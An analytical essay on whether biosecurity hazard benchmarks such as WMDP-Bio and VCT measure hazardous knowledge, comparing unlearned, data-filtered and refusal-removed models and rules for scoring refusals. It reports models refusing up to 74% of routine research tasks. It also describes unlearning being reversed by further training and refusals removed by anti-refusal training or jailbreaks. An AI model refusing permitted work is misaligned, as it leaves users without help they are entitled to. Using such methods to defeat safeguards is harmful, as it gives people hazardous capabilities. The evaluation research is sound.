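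A model that has lost all its virology would score low on WMDP-Bio whether the benchmark measures specifically hazardous knowledge or virology in general. An altered model that kept introductory virology and still failed WMDP-Bio would help to distinguish these possibilities, and the unused biology papers are a reasonable place to start.

### The withheld questions

The final version of the WMDP paper compares Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the 122 withheld biology questions with its accuracy on the public ones. The two were close both before and after unlearning.

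A model that could no longer answer the public questions after unlearning could no longer answer the sensitive ones either. This suggests that unlearning removed the dangerous material as well as the milder material that the public questions cover.

The similar scores on the public and withheld questions don't show that the two sets have anything narrower than virology in common. Zephyr-7B had also lost its knowledge of introductory virology, so it would probably do badly on virology questions of any kind. The withheld questions were written through the same process as the public ones and may be based on the same papers, which RMU trained on. With only 122 questions, each score has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a moderate difference between the sets could have gone unnoticed.

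### Suppressed and absent knowledge

When an unlearned model picks the wrong answer, the knowledge may be absent from its weights, or it may be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but ordinary questions no longer elicit it. The model resembles a novice only if the knowledge is absent.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds a middle level at which the model's internal representations have partly faded. It classifies most current methods as suppression and finds none that reliably matches retraining without the data.

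A stricter definition of removal comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, who use the founding of the World Health Organization as an example. It was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, a model trained on that fact would have slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if, afterwards, nobody could tell from the weights which year was the true one. In symbols,

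I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU met such a standard. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. They also ran an automated attack using one prompt for each subject, which quickly got answers from the original Yi-34B but only gibberish from the unlearned copy.

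Neither result is conclusive. Deeb and Roger point out that a probe detects information in the activations and can miss information in the weights that the model is not currently using. Probes fail on RMU models even when other attacks can still get answers from them. Li and colleagues wrote that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers. They also found that further training on the hazardous cybersecurity text restored the WMDP-Cyber score.

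The model may have recovered the knowledge simply by learning it again from the text, which contains it. Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to rule this out. They took sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and used unlearning to remove all of them from a model. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. If the model had truly lost those other facts, it would have had to guess them.

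Deeb and Roger gave the unlearned model and the original model the same extra training, then tested both on facts left out of that training. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on those facts divided by the original model's. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method they tried, including RMU, so the unlearned model mostly did not have to guess. One of their sets of facts came from WMDP.

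Most of the knowledge was still in the model after the removal, though the ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because a model with no knowledge would still get a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original scored 65%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which is 32 points above guessing, or 80% of the original's 40-point margin.

Deeb and Roger also checked their method on a case where they knew the answer. They taught a model invented birthdays in one half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the other half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and the extra training brought it back to 83%. In a separate check, a model that had never seen the birthdays reached only 31% after the same training, so the training was not supplying the answers.

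Failing to recover facts with this test would not prove that a model belongs in a low group, because the model might still contain the facts, each hidden separately. The test also needs independent facts, so Deeb and Roger first had to remove the WMDP questions that depend on skill or share information with other questions. A troubleshooting test such as VCT measures almost entirely skill, so this method could not easily show whether a model had lost it.

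Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the performance of models unlearned with RMU or LLMU. Unrelated data can't have taught them the missing biology. Simple rewording of the questions sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold. A rise that large requires a starting score below 10%, but a model that merely lacked the knowledge would score about 25% by guessing on a four-option test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undo earlier safeguards of this type, whereas models trained on filtered data resist for more than ten times as long.

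*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) provides the clearest case of suppression. Its method redirects a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Cyber fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. This gives a selectivity of 15.8, slightly better than the 14.8 that RMU achieved on the same model and test. Yet the model had lost no knowledge, since its weights were unchanged. Selectivity can therefore show that a change was confined to one subject, but not whether the model's knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

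If a hazard benchmark is supposed to detect knowledge that a model holds, the redirected Zephyr-7B belongs in the high group with the original, but its WMDP-Cyber score puts it in the low group.

Li and colleagues had in mind unlearned models that a company runs on its own servers, where users see only the answers. For such a model, a low score fairly describes the help an ordinary user would get. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further, the same score may badly understate what a determined user could obtain. A researcher who uses an unlearned model as the low group therefore needs to decide whether the test should measure the answers a model gives or the knowledge it contains.

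### Known-groups tests of forgetting itself

Researchers measure whether a model has forgotten something in many ways, and some have now validated these measures on known groups. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 versions of a small model on material that included facts about invented authors, and 30 on similar material without those facts. Because the authors do not exist, no model could have learned about them elsewhere. The researchers then tested how well 12 measures distinguished the two groups.

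The figure reported for each measure is the chance that a random model with the knowledge scores higher than a random model without it, which can also be calculated for experts and novices. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. The weakest measure, the probability a model assigns to a reworded correct answer, would therefore rank nearly three in ten pairs incorrectly. ROUGE, a common measure of overlap between the model's wording and the correct answer, reached 0.79.

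Dorna and colleagues then applied the measures to about 400 unlearned models. A model that has lost a set of facts should learn them no faster than one that never had them. By ROUGE score, many of the unlearned models learned them faster, which suggests that unlearning had not fully removed the facts.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), a follow-up with the same kind of groups, compared 20 measures, and one based on a model's internal activations ranked first. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the approach to models that handle images as well as text. Measures based only on a model's answers apparently miss something that internal measures can detect, though none of this work has yet been done on hazard benchmarks.

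The results may not transfer directly to models whose hazardous knowledge was removed after training. The model learned about the invented authors in a late round of training, whereas models learn virology during their original training. Deeb and Roger found that knowledge added late was easier to remove permanently. For the birthdays they invented, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%.

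An unlearned model can also appear to know less than one that never had the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues combined four measures into a score on which a higher number means less knowledge. The model that had never seen facts about the invented authors scored 0.31. Models trained on those facts and then unlearned scored 0.47 with RMU and 0.97 with another method, GradDiff. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) similarly found that methods that work by suppression produce models that behave less like one retrained without the data than gentler methods do. In machine learning more generally, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes models that score almost zero on the removed data while their internal representations remain far from those of a retrained model.

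When an unlearned model scores lower than a model that never learned the subject, using it as the low group in a known-groups test makes the gap look larger than it should be. A benchmark could separate an original model from its unlearned copy by 40 points, but separate the original from a model that never learned the subject by much less.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much of this apparent ignorance is real, using medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. They trained models from scratch on text with most medical documents removed, then applied RMU to a copy of each. They measured ignorance by how improbable the correct answers to medical questions were under each model, relative to a model trained on the unfiltered text. In the largest models, with about a billion parameters, this figure was 1.27 after filtering alone and 4.69 with RMU added.

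The researchers then trained both copies on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as the model trained on everything. The RMU copy needed only 1.47 times as much of this training as the filtered one, and the ratio was between 1.34 and 1.43 at the three smaller sizes. The two copies' answers had been very different, but they needed similar amounts of training to match that model on medical text.

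## Models trained without the hazardous data

A data-filtered model is trained without the hazardous documents. If researchers train a second model in the same way on the full data, the two models differ only in whether their training data included those documents. Each model needs its own training run, but the pair provides the best-controlled reference groups available.

### Why twins make a good comparison

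Virologists differ from novices in schooling and much else, and an unlearned model usually retains most of the knowledge it appears to have lost. Comparing two models trained the same way, except that the hazardous data was filtered out for one of them, avoids both problems. The filtered model belongs in the low-knowledge group because of its training data, so assigning it there doesn't require a test score.

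In practice, filtering doesn't separate out hazardous knowledge cleanly, because removing a paper on a dangerous virus also removes the general biology and technical English it contains. Researchers must also replace the removed text, or the filtered model will be trained on less. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models twice on a small part of the remaining text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic drew replacements from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents.

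Random variation between training runs is harder to deal with. One of O'Brien and colleagues' runs took about five days on 128 high-end chips, and when a run takes that much computing power, researchers usually train only one model of each kind. A random difference between two runs can then look like an effect of the filter.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. Each model processed 500 billion tokens of web pages, then 50 billion tokens with a much larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer material. The researchers chose this mixture partly to raise scores on WMDP-Bio, and trained until the unfiltered model passed 50%. Otherwise, the high group might have had too little hazardous knowledge for a filter to make any difference.

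The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which a language model had extracted from papers supplied with WMDP-Bio. A small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

The table gives scores in per cent for the unfiltered model and two filtered ones, with selectivity again measured against MMLU.

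| Filter | Documents removed, first phase | Documents removed, final phase | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 52.8 | 44.9 | – |
| Word list only | 8.4% | 9.4% | 39.9 | 43.2 | 12.9 − 1.7 = 11.2 |
| Word list, plus classifier in the final phase | 8.4% | 5.0% | 41.2 | 44.8 | 11.6 − 0.1 = 11.5 |

The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model on the hazard benchmark and about as well on everything else, as expected if WMDP-Bio measures knowledge from the removed documents. Chance is an unlikely explanation. O'Brien and colleagues trained four filtered models, including one that used both filtering stages throughout. On a set of questions that are harder to guess, all four scored between 34.0% and 36.8%, compared with 43.0% for the unfiltered model.

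A single pair of models would have been less convincing, because scores on some tests evidently vary by several points between runs for reasons unrelated to the filter's purpose. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, one of the filtered models scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one, and there is no obvious reason why removing virology papers should help with that.

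Filtering the training data lowered WMDP-Bio scores much less than unlearning did. The unfiltered model scored 27.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and the stricter filter removed 46% of that margin. RMU, an unlearning method, removed 84% of Zephyr-7B's margin. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it fits the evidence that an unlearned model can appear to know less than a model that never learned the subject.

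Filtered models might also score low because the filter removed multiple-choice biology questions, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, from which they had again removed anything the word list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the harder-to-guess questions, so the gap between them stayed the same.

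O'Brien and colleagues also rewrote biology papers to make the facts wrong and added them to a filtered model's training data. They expected its score to fall further, but on several measures it rose. False biology can't have taught the model true answers, and they suspect that it made the model better at guessing from the wording of the options. Part of a WMDP-Bio score therefore reflects something other than knowledge, even in a model whose training data they controlled.

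The filter also removed a lot of harmless biology. In a test set that included ordinary web pages, the word list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but these made up less than half of the documents it flagged. The list includes terms such as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics". When O'Brien and colleagues tested whether knowledge of harmless biology had survived, they left out MMLU's virology questions because these overlap so much with WMDP-Bio. Like Li and colleagues' unlearned models, their twins therefore leave doubt about whether WMDP-Bio measures anything narrower than virology.

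### Whether the filtered models stayed ignorant

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resist further training for much longer than models with earlier safeguards. The finding is based on 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the papers supplied with WMDP-Bio.

The researchers also ran a gentler and more informative test, training the models further on Wikipedia text, which contains little relevant to the questions in WMDP-Bio. The filtered models' scores did not change, but the training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on harmful text. Training on unrelated data had undone RMU in much the same way.

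O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. That matters when the filter is used as a safeguard, but less in a known-groups test, which only requires the filtered model to lack the knowledge at the time of testing.

### Open-book and closed-book tests

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered the questions without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

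The filtered and unfiltered models both performed well on the open-book version. They differ in what knowledge they have stored, but this version only requires finding the answer in the supplied text. A filtered model is therefore a valid low group only for a closed-book test. If a researcher gave both models a search engine and found no gap between their scores on a hazard benchmark, that would not be evidence against the benchmark.

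In the human comparisons on VCT, both virologists and novices could search the web, so the results show what virology training adds even with web access. Comparing twin models, one trained with the hazardous data and one without, measures the value of stored knowledge when neither has a search engine. A benchmark might separate the human groups but not the twin models, or the reverse.

Models with circuit breaking did badly even on the open-book questions. This may be desirable in a safeguard, but it makes them an odd choice for the low-scoring group, since a human novice would have found the answer in the text provided. The filtered models resemble novices more closely in this respect. Combining the open-book format with training that restored the harmful knowledge defeated every safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

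They also point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model, so open-book performance may add little to the danger. That seems right for short, clear abstracts, but less convincing for a long technical paper that the person could not follow alone.

### How the filter and the model's size affect the gap

Anthropic's paired models, one trained with the hazardous data and one without, showed a much smaller gap. At what Chen and colleagues call a medium model size, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of error of 0.4 points on each figure and no significant loss on the harmless tests. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so filtering removed a third of that lead. This is fairly close to the 46% in O'Brien and colleagues' study, although the raw gap was 2.9 points here and 12.9 points in theirs.

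One of Anthropic's filters, which added a second check by a much larger language model, did not work at all. The larger model had sorted sample documents better than any other classifier, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazard questions than models trained on everything. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sample documents, which a language model had written, were unlike real training data. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model belongs in the low group because its training data was filtered, and someone has to check that the filter worked on the real documents.

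In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because they could not afford models large enough to show any sign of dangerous abilities. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models, removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute about 30-fold, while removing tokens was equivalent to cutting it more than 7,000-fold.

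After token filtering, the largest models scored at about the level of guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Smaller models could not show the effect on such exams because even the unfiltered versions were too weak. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered small models would have wrongly suggested that the exams do not measure medical knowledge.

The gap in Rathi and Radford's study widened as models grew. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, after removing subjects that included virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics from the training data. The gap remained small on subjects that stayed in the data. They also kept general scientific papers in every model's training data, formatted like the removed ones, so that a filtered model would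 not do badly just because the format was unfamiliar.

Whether the gap grows depends partly on how it is measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured the improbability of correct medical answers, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models did not grow. It was 1.39 at 113 million parameters and 1.27 at a billion. These findings need not conflict, because each further reduction in error takes more computing as a model improves, so a gap that stays constant in error can grow when measured in computing.

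Glarou and Jaggi also measured how much filtering harmed performance in biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep. At a billion parameters, the difference in biology was 0.44, about a third of the difference in medicine. Even a filter that works well makes the low group somewhat worse at neighbouring subjects, and researchers running a known-groups test should report this loss alongside the hazard score.

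### Protein models and a single family of viruses

The most detailed twin experiment used ESM-2, a family of protein language models trained to fill in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

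They used four filters of decreasing breadth, each removing a subset of what the one before had removed:

- all viral proteins and their close relatives
- all viral proteins
- proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants
- proteins from viruses that infect humans

Maiwald and colleagues trained only the two broadest versions at 3 billion parameters. They trained all the models for the same number of steps and tested them on viral and non-viral proteins in three tasks.

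| Task | What the model does | Effect of filtering on viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Fills in hidden amino acids | Significantly worse at every size |
| Mutation effects | Ranks mutations by their effect, for comparison with laboratory measurements | Significantly worse only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters |
| Contact prediction | Supplies internal signals from which a simple classifier works out which distant parts of a protein touch | Worse from 150 million parameters upwards |

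On non-viral proteins, language modelling and mutation prediction hardly changed, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models. The broadest filter removed only 4.8% of the data, so a general shortage of training material can't explain the losses on viral proteins.

The results for mutations show how a sound test can fail to separate a filtered model from its unfiltered twin when both are small. The score is a rank correlation with laboratory results, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On viral mutations, filtering lowered the score by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071. The difference between these gains almost equals the gap at 3 billion, so the twins must have scored about the same at 8 million. At that size,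 the unfiltered model had learned so little about viral mutations that filtering made almost no difference. On non-viral mutations, both models improved by about 0.23 over the same range of sizes.

Most of the decline in performance was on one family of viruses, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, this family accounted for about 77.5% of the decline in language modelling, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. For mutations, Maiwald and colleagues had 31 sets of viral measurements, six from Retroviridae. The average decline was 0.342 on those six and 0.124 across all 31, so the six account for just over half of the total (6 × 0.342 = 2.05, out of 31 × 0.124 = 3.84).

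No other family showed a fall that could be confidently distinguished from zero. The average fall for Flaviviridae, the family of dengue and Zika, was 0.294, but that comes from three sets of measurements. For the family that includes influenza, it was 0.018 across nine sets. Testing only influenza would have shown no difference between the two models, even though one had been trained without any influenza proteins.

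This pattern probably reflects how well the unfiltered model already predicted each viral family. It predicted retroviral proteins far better than those of any other family, and filtering tended to reduce performance more on families that it had predicted well. The influenza result may therefore mean that ESM-2 predicts influenza proteins poorly whether or not it is trained on the data. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 does worse than other protein models on viral proteins in general.

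At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised prediction error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. Narrower filters mainly worsened predictions for the families they removed, which suggests that the model could not easily generalize from one family's proteins to another's.

Maiwald and colleagues then gave the models the missing sequences. This restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The filter is therefore a weak safeguard, but the recovery is good evidence that the missing data caused the gap.

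The study's main weakness is that it has only one training run per combination of model size and filter. Performance on viral language modelling fell at every size, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact differences between sizes are less certain.

### Evo 2, a filtered model without a twin

The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version with BioRiskEval. BioRiskEval's three tests measure how well a model predicts the genetic sequences of human viruses, ranks viral mutations, and predicts the lethality of influenza strains in mice.

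As released, Evo 2 ranked viral mutations barely better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.034. Training on viral sequences raised this to 0.164, close to the score of ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

ESM-2 differs from Evo 2 in more than its training data. It reads proteins instead of DNA, and the researchers had to score its predictions differently, so the comparison doesn't show that a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one. No one knows what Evo 2 would have scored if it had trained on viral genomes from the start. Its 0.034 might reflect the filter, or models of this type might rank protein mutations poorly whatever data they train on. Maiwald and colleagues make the same criticism of another study that added viral data to Evo 2.

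Wei and colleagues also found that the model contained information that its low score did not reflect. They trained a linear probe, like the ones Li and colleagues used on unlearned models, to predict the laboratory measurements from Evo 2's activations. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159 without further training of Evo 2 itself. A probe for the lethality of influenza strains reached 0.46.

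Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter. However, a probe also learns from the measurements used to train it, which weakens the evidence. They ran the same procedure on Llama 3.1, a language model with no training on genetic sequences. Evo 2's correlation on mutations was 53% higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10, roughly two thirds of Evo 2's.

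An unfiltered Evo 2 would make these figures much easier to interpret. A score of 0.16 under the same probe would mean that the filter had changed only the model's outputs, while 0.40 would mean that it had removed a great deal of knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues' contact prediction task allows this sort of comparison because it also uses a model's internal signals. On that task, filtering lowered the largest ESM-2 model's score on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points, so some of the missing knowledge was missing internally as well.

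### The OpenAI models that showed no gap

One comparison of large commercial models had the opposite result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAI models, the open-weight gpt-oss and the closed o4-mini. When preparing gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity text and cut several biology datasets by about half, but it did not make those cuts for o4-mini. The two models performed similarly on general tests, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology.

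Researchers compared gpt-oss with another model after training both in the same way to stop refusing requests, so that refusals could not distort the scores. They found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest, and concluded that the reduction in its biology training data had no substantial effect.

If gpt-oss had less biological knowledge, this would be a failed known-groups test and a reason to doubt the biology benchmarks. But the reduction may have been too mild. Half of a large body of biology text is still a lot, and the halved datasets may have overlapped with others that OpenAI left alone. Halving the data might be roughly comparable to a twofold cut in training compute, whereas document filtering had a 30-fold effect in Rathi and Radford's largest models.

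The filter for hazardous text may not have been a difference between the models either. OpenAI reused it from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and Wallace and colleagues mention only the halved datasets as a difference from o4-mini. If both models' data went through the same filter, neither model was trained on the hazardous documents it removed, and the comparison tested only the effect of training on less ordinary biology.

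The models were also poorly matched. OpenAI did not build them to differ only in the hazardous data, and they may differ in size, other training data and later training. Any of these differences could have offset a loss of biological knowledge in gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues matched the models on general tests that included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but some of those questions are about biology. If gpt-oss had lost biological knowledge and still equalled o4-mini on GPQA, it was probably stronger in other subjects, which could have helped it on the biology tests too.

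Outsiders can't check how large these differences are. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models.

The benchmarks could also be at fault. Several of the biology tests require a model to find errors in a protocol or explain a failed experiment, which a model that reasons well might do with fairly little knowledge of biology. The tests would then measure reasoning more than knowledge, and two models with equal reasoning ability would score alike regardless of their training data. The tests would still be useful, because an attacker could also benefit from the reasoning, but a high score would be weaker evidence of hazardous knowledge. The influenza result for ESM-2 shows that a test can miss a large, deliberate difference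 in training data.

Finally, gpt-oss may have inferred some of the information missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from phrases quoted in those documents. Roland and colleagues trained models on children's stories after removing every story on certain topics. A model trained without stories about deadlines predicted such stories as well as the full-data model had when it was about 65% of the way through training.

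However, Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that larger models lost more from filtering, which is hard to explain if larger models are better at filling the gaps. But the largest model in these studies had 5 billion parameters, while gpt-oss has about 120 billion.

The mild reduction and the poor matching are enough to explain the result, so the result is weak evidence against the biology tests. OpenAI could get a clearer answer by training three smaller models that differ only in their biology data: one with all of it, one with half and one with none. If the model with none scored no lower than the model with all, the tests would be at fault. If the model with none scored much lower but the model with half did not, halving the data was unlikely to produce a visible gap in the first place.

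## Models with refusals removed or with added domain training

Researchers can make the high group by strengthening a model, instead of making the low group by weakening one. A helpful-only model should have the same knowledge as the released version but answer more questions. Fine-tuning a model on domain material should increase its knowledge or capabilities.

A domain-fine-tuned model scoring higher than its original is evidence about what the benchmark measures. A helpful-only model, however, may outscore the released version only because it refuses less often.

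### How refusals can fake a separation

Suppose a released model knows the answers to half the questions on a hazard benchmark but refuses 40% of all questions at random. If refusals count as zero, it scores 30%, while a helpful-only version with the same knowledge scores 50%. This 20-point gap is larger than the one between virologists and unaided novices on VCT, but it comes entirely from refusals. Harmless questions written in alarming language would separate the two versions just as well.

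The inference also fails when researchers change willingness and ability together. If they remove a model's refusals, train it in biology, and compare it with the released version, they can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the biology training. They also need to test a helpful-only version, with refusals removed but no added biology training. Comparing it with the released version measures the effect of willingness, and comparing it with the biology-trained version measures the effect of the added training.

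Removing refusals may also change a model's ability by accident. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two versions on only the questions that the released version answered. If the training changed only the model's willingness to answer, the scores should match.

### The gpt-oss experiment

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues made both kinds of strengthened model from gpt-oss to estimate the worst a skilled attacker could do with it. They made the helpful-only version by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed about the same. The biology version had the same anti-refusal training, plus biology data (some from public benchmarks, including WMDP) and practice using a web browser.

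Refusals had the largest effect on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. Experts score about 20%, and the biology version scored higher than that.

Refusals fully explain the zero, and gpt-oss may have had enough knowledge to beat the experts before anyone modified it. The difference between these two scores could therefore greatly overstate how sensitive the test is to biological training. The helpful-only version is the right baseline for judging what the biology data added.

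The released model rarely refused on the other main biology tests, so refusals distort those comparisons much less. One was an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, in which the model must explain how to fix a protocol. In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind experts on this skill, so Wallace and colleagues had another model insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. The trained model still scored below the expert baseline of 54%, which is the level of a strong expert (the 80th percentile).

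Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to the anti-refusal training and the browser. By their account, the biology data contributed fairly little, and a gain from the browser is weak evidence of greater stored knowledge. On TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols not available online, the original gpt-oss already scored higher than the other open models in the study, as did the biology version.

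Those other models also refused questions on Gryphon Free Response. The researchers got answers by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and by sampling repeatedly and discarding the refusals. These methods avoid retraining, but a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, so a low score from a jailbroken model is hard to interpret.

### Scoring the questions a model refuses

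Most benchmark results come from models that nobody has retrained, so testers need a rule for scoring refusals. They can count refusals as wrong, count them as correct, or leave out the refused questions, which is called refusal-corrected scoring.

Let r be the share of questions refused, c the accuracy on the questions answered, and u the accuracy the model would have had on the refused questions. Then:

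- refusals counted as wrong: (1 − r) × c
- refusals left out: c
- refusals counted as correct: (1 − r) × c + r
- score if the model had answered everything: (1 − r) × c + r × u

Nobody can observe u without getting the model to answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives two sets of scores, one counting refusals as wrong and the other counting them as correct. The column that excludes refusals is calculated from both sets, assuming that no refusal earned any marks. All figures are percentages.

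| Test | Expert level | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31 | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 |

The rule for scoring refusals matters most on the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 four-option questions about things people usually learn only by working in the field. Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals. It falls well short of the expert level if refusals count as wrong and exceeds it under either of the other rules. To reach 80%, it would have needed to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. Guessing on all 16 would have added about four correct answers, for a total score of 70%.

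An older model's score also depends on how refusals are counted. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65% on this test with refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% with them counted as correct. Excluding refusals gives about 80%, about the same as the experts' score.

Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper limit on a model's score, which is sensible when a company is deciding how many safeguards the model needs. It is a bad rule for comparing groups, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused more than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to safety training. If refusals count as wrong, Astra scores 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, almost the same as the 48.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier.

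### Why refusal-corrected scores are biased

Refusal-corrected scoring looks like a fair compromise, but it assumes that a model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. Subtracting the score the model would have had on the whole test from c gives the error:

c − [(1 − r) × c + r × u] = r × (c − u)

The error is small if the model refuses few questions, or if the refused questions are about as hard for it as the rest.

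In its 2026 tests of GPT-5.5, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of HPCT questions and more than half of MBCT questions, while GPT-5.4 refused 35% of HPCT questions. Both scored higher on the HPCT questions they answered than GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% and refused almost none. If GPT-5.4 would have been 20 points less accurate on the questions it refused, its corrected score (its accuracy on the questions it answered) is 7 points too high. The same difference would make Opus 4's corrected score at least 18 points too high.

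One can calculate the limits on a model's score without knowing u. Suppose each model got 65% of its answered questions right. GPT-5.4 would then have scored between 42% (with every refused question wrong) and 77% (with every one right). Experts averaged 31% on HPCT, so GPT-5.4 would beat their average even at its lower limit. Opus 4 would have scored between about 6% and 97%, which is compatible with almost any level of ability. SecureBio sensibly fades the points on its charts for models that refuse more than a quarter of a test, and adds a warning sign for those that refuse more than 90%.

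LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* suggests that the questions a model refuses are not always the most dangerous ones. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Corrected scores would always be too high if models refused only the most dangerous questions and those were also the hardest, but some of the refused questions on a hazard benchmark may be ordinary ones that the model would have found easy, which would make the corrected score too low.

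Models also differ in what they refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal rates on prompts a public model should decline vary by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models. The corrected scores of two models may therefore come from quite different sets of questions. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered is safer, although few may be left.

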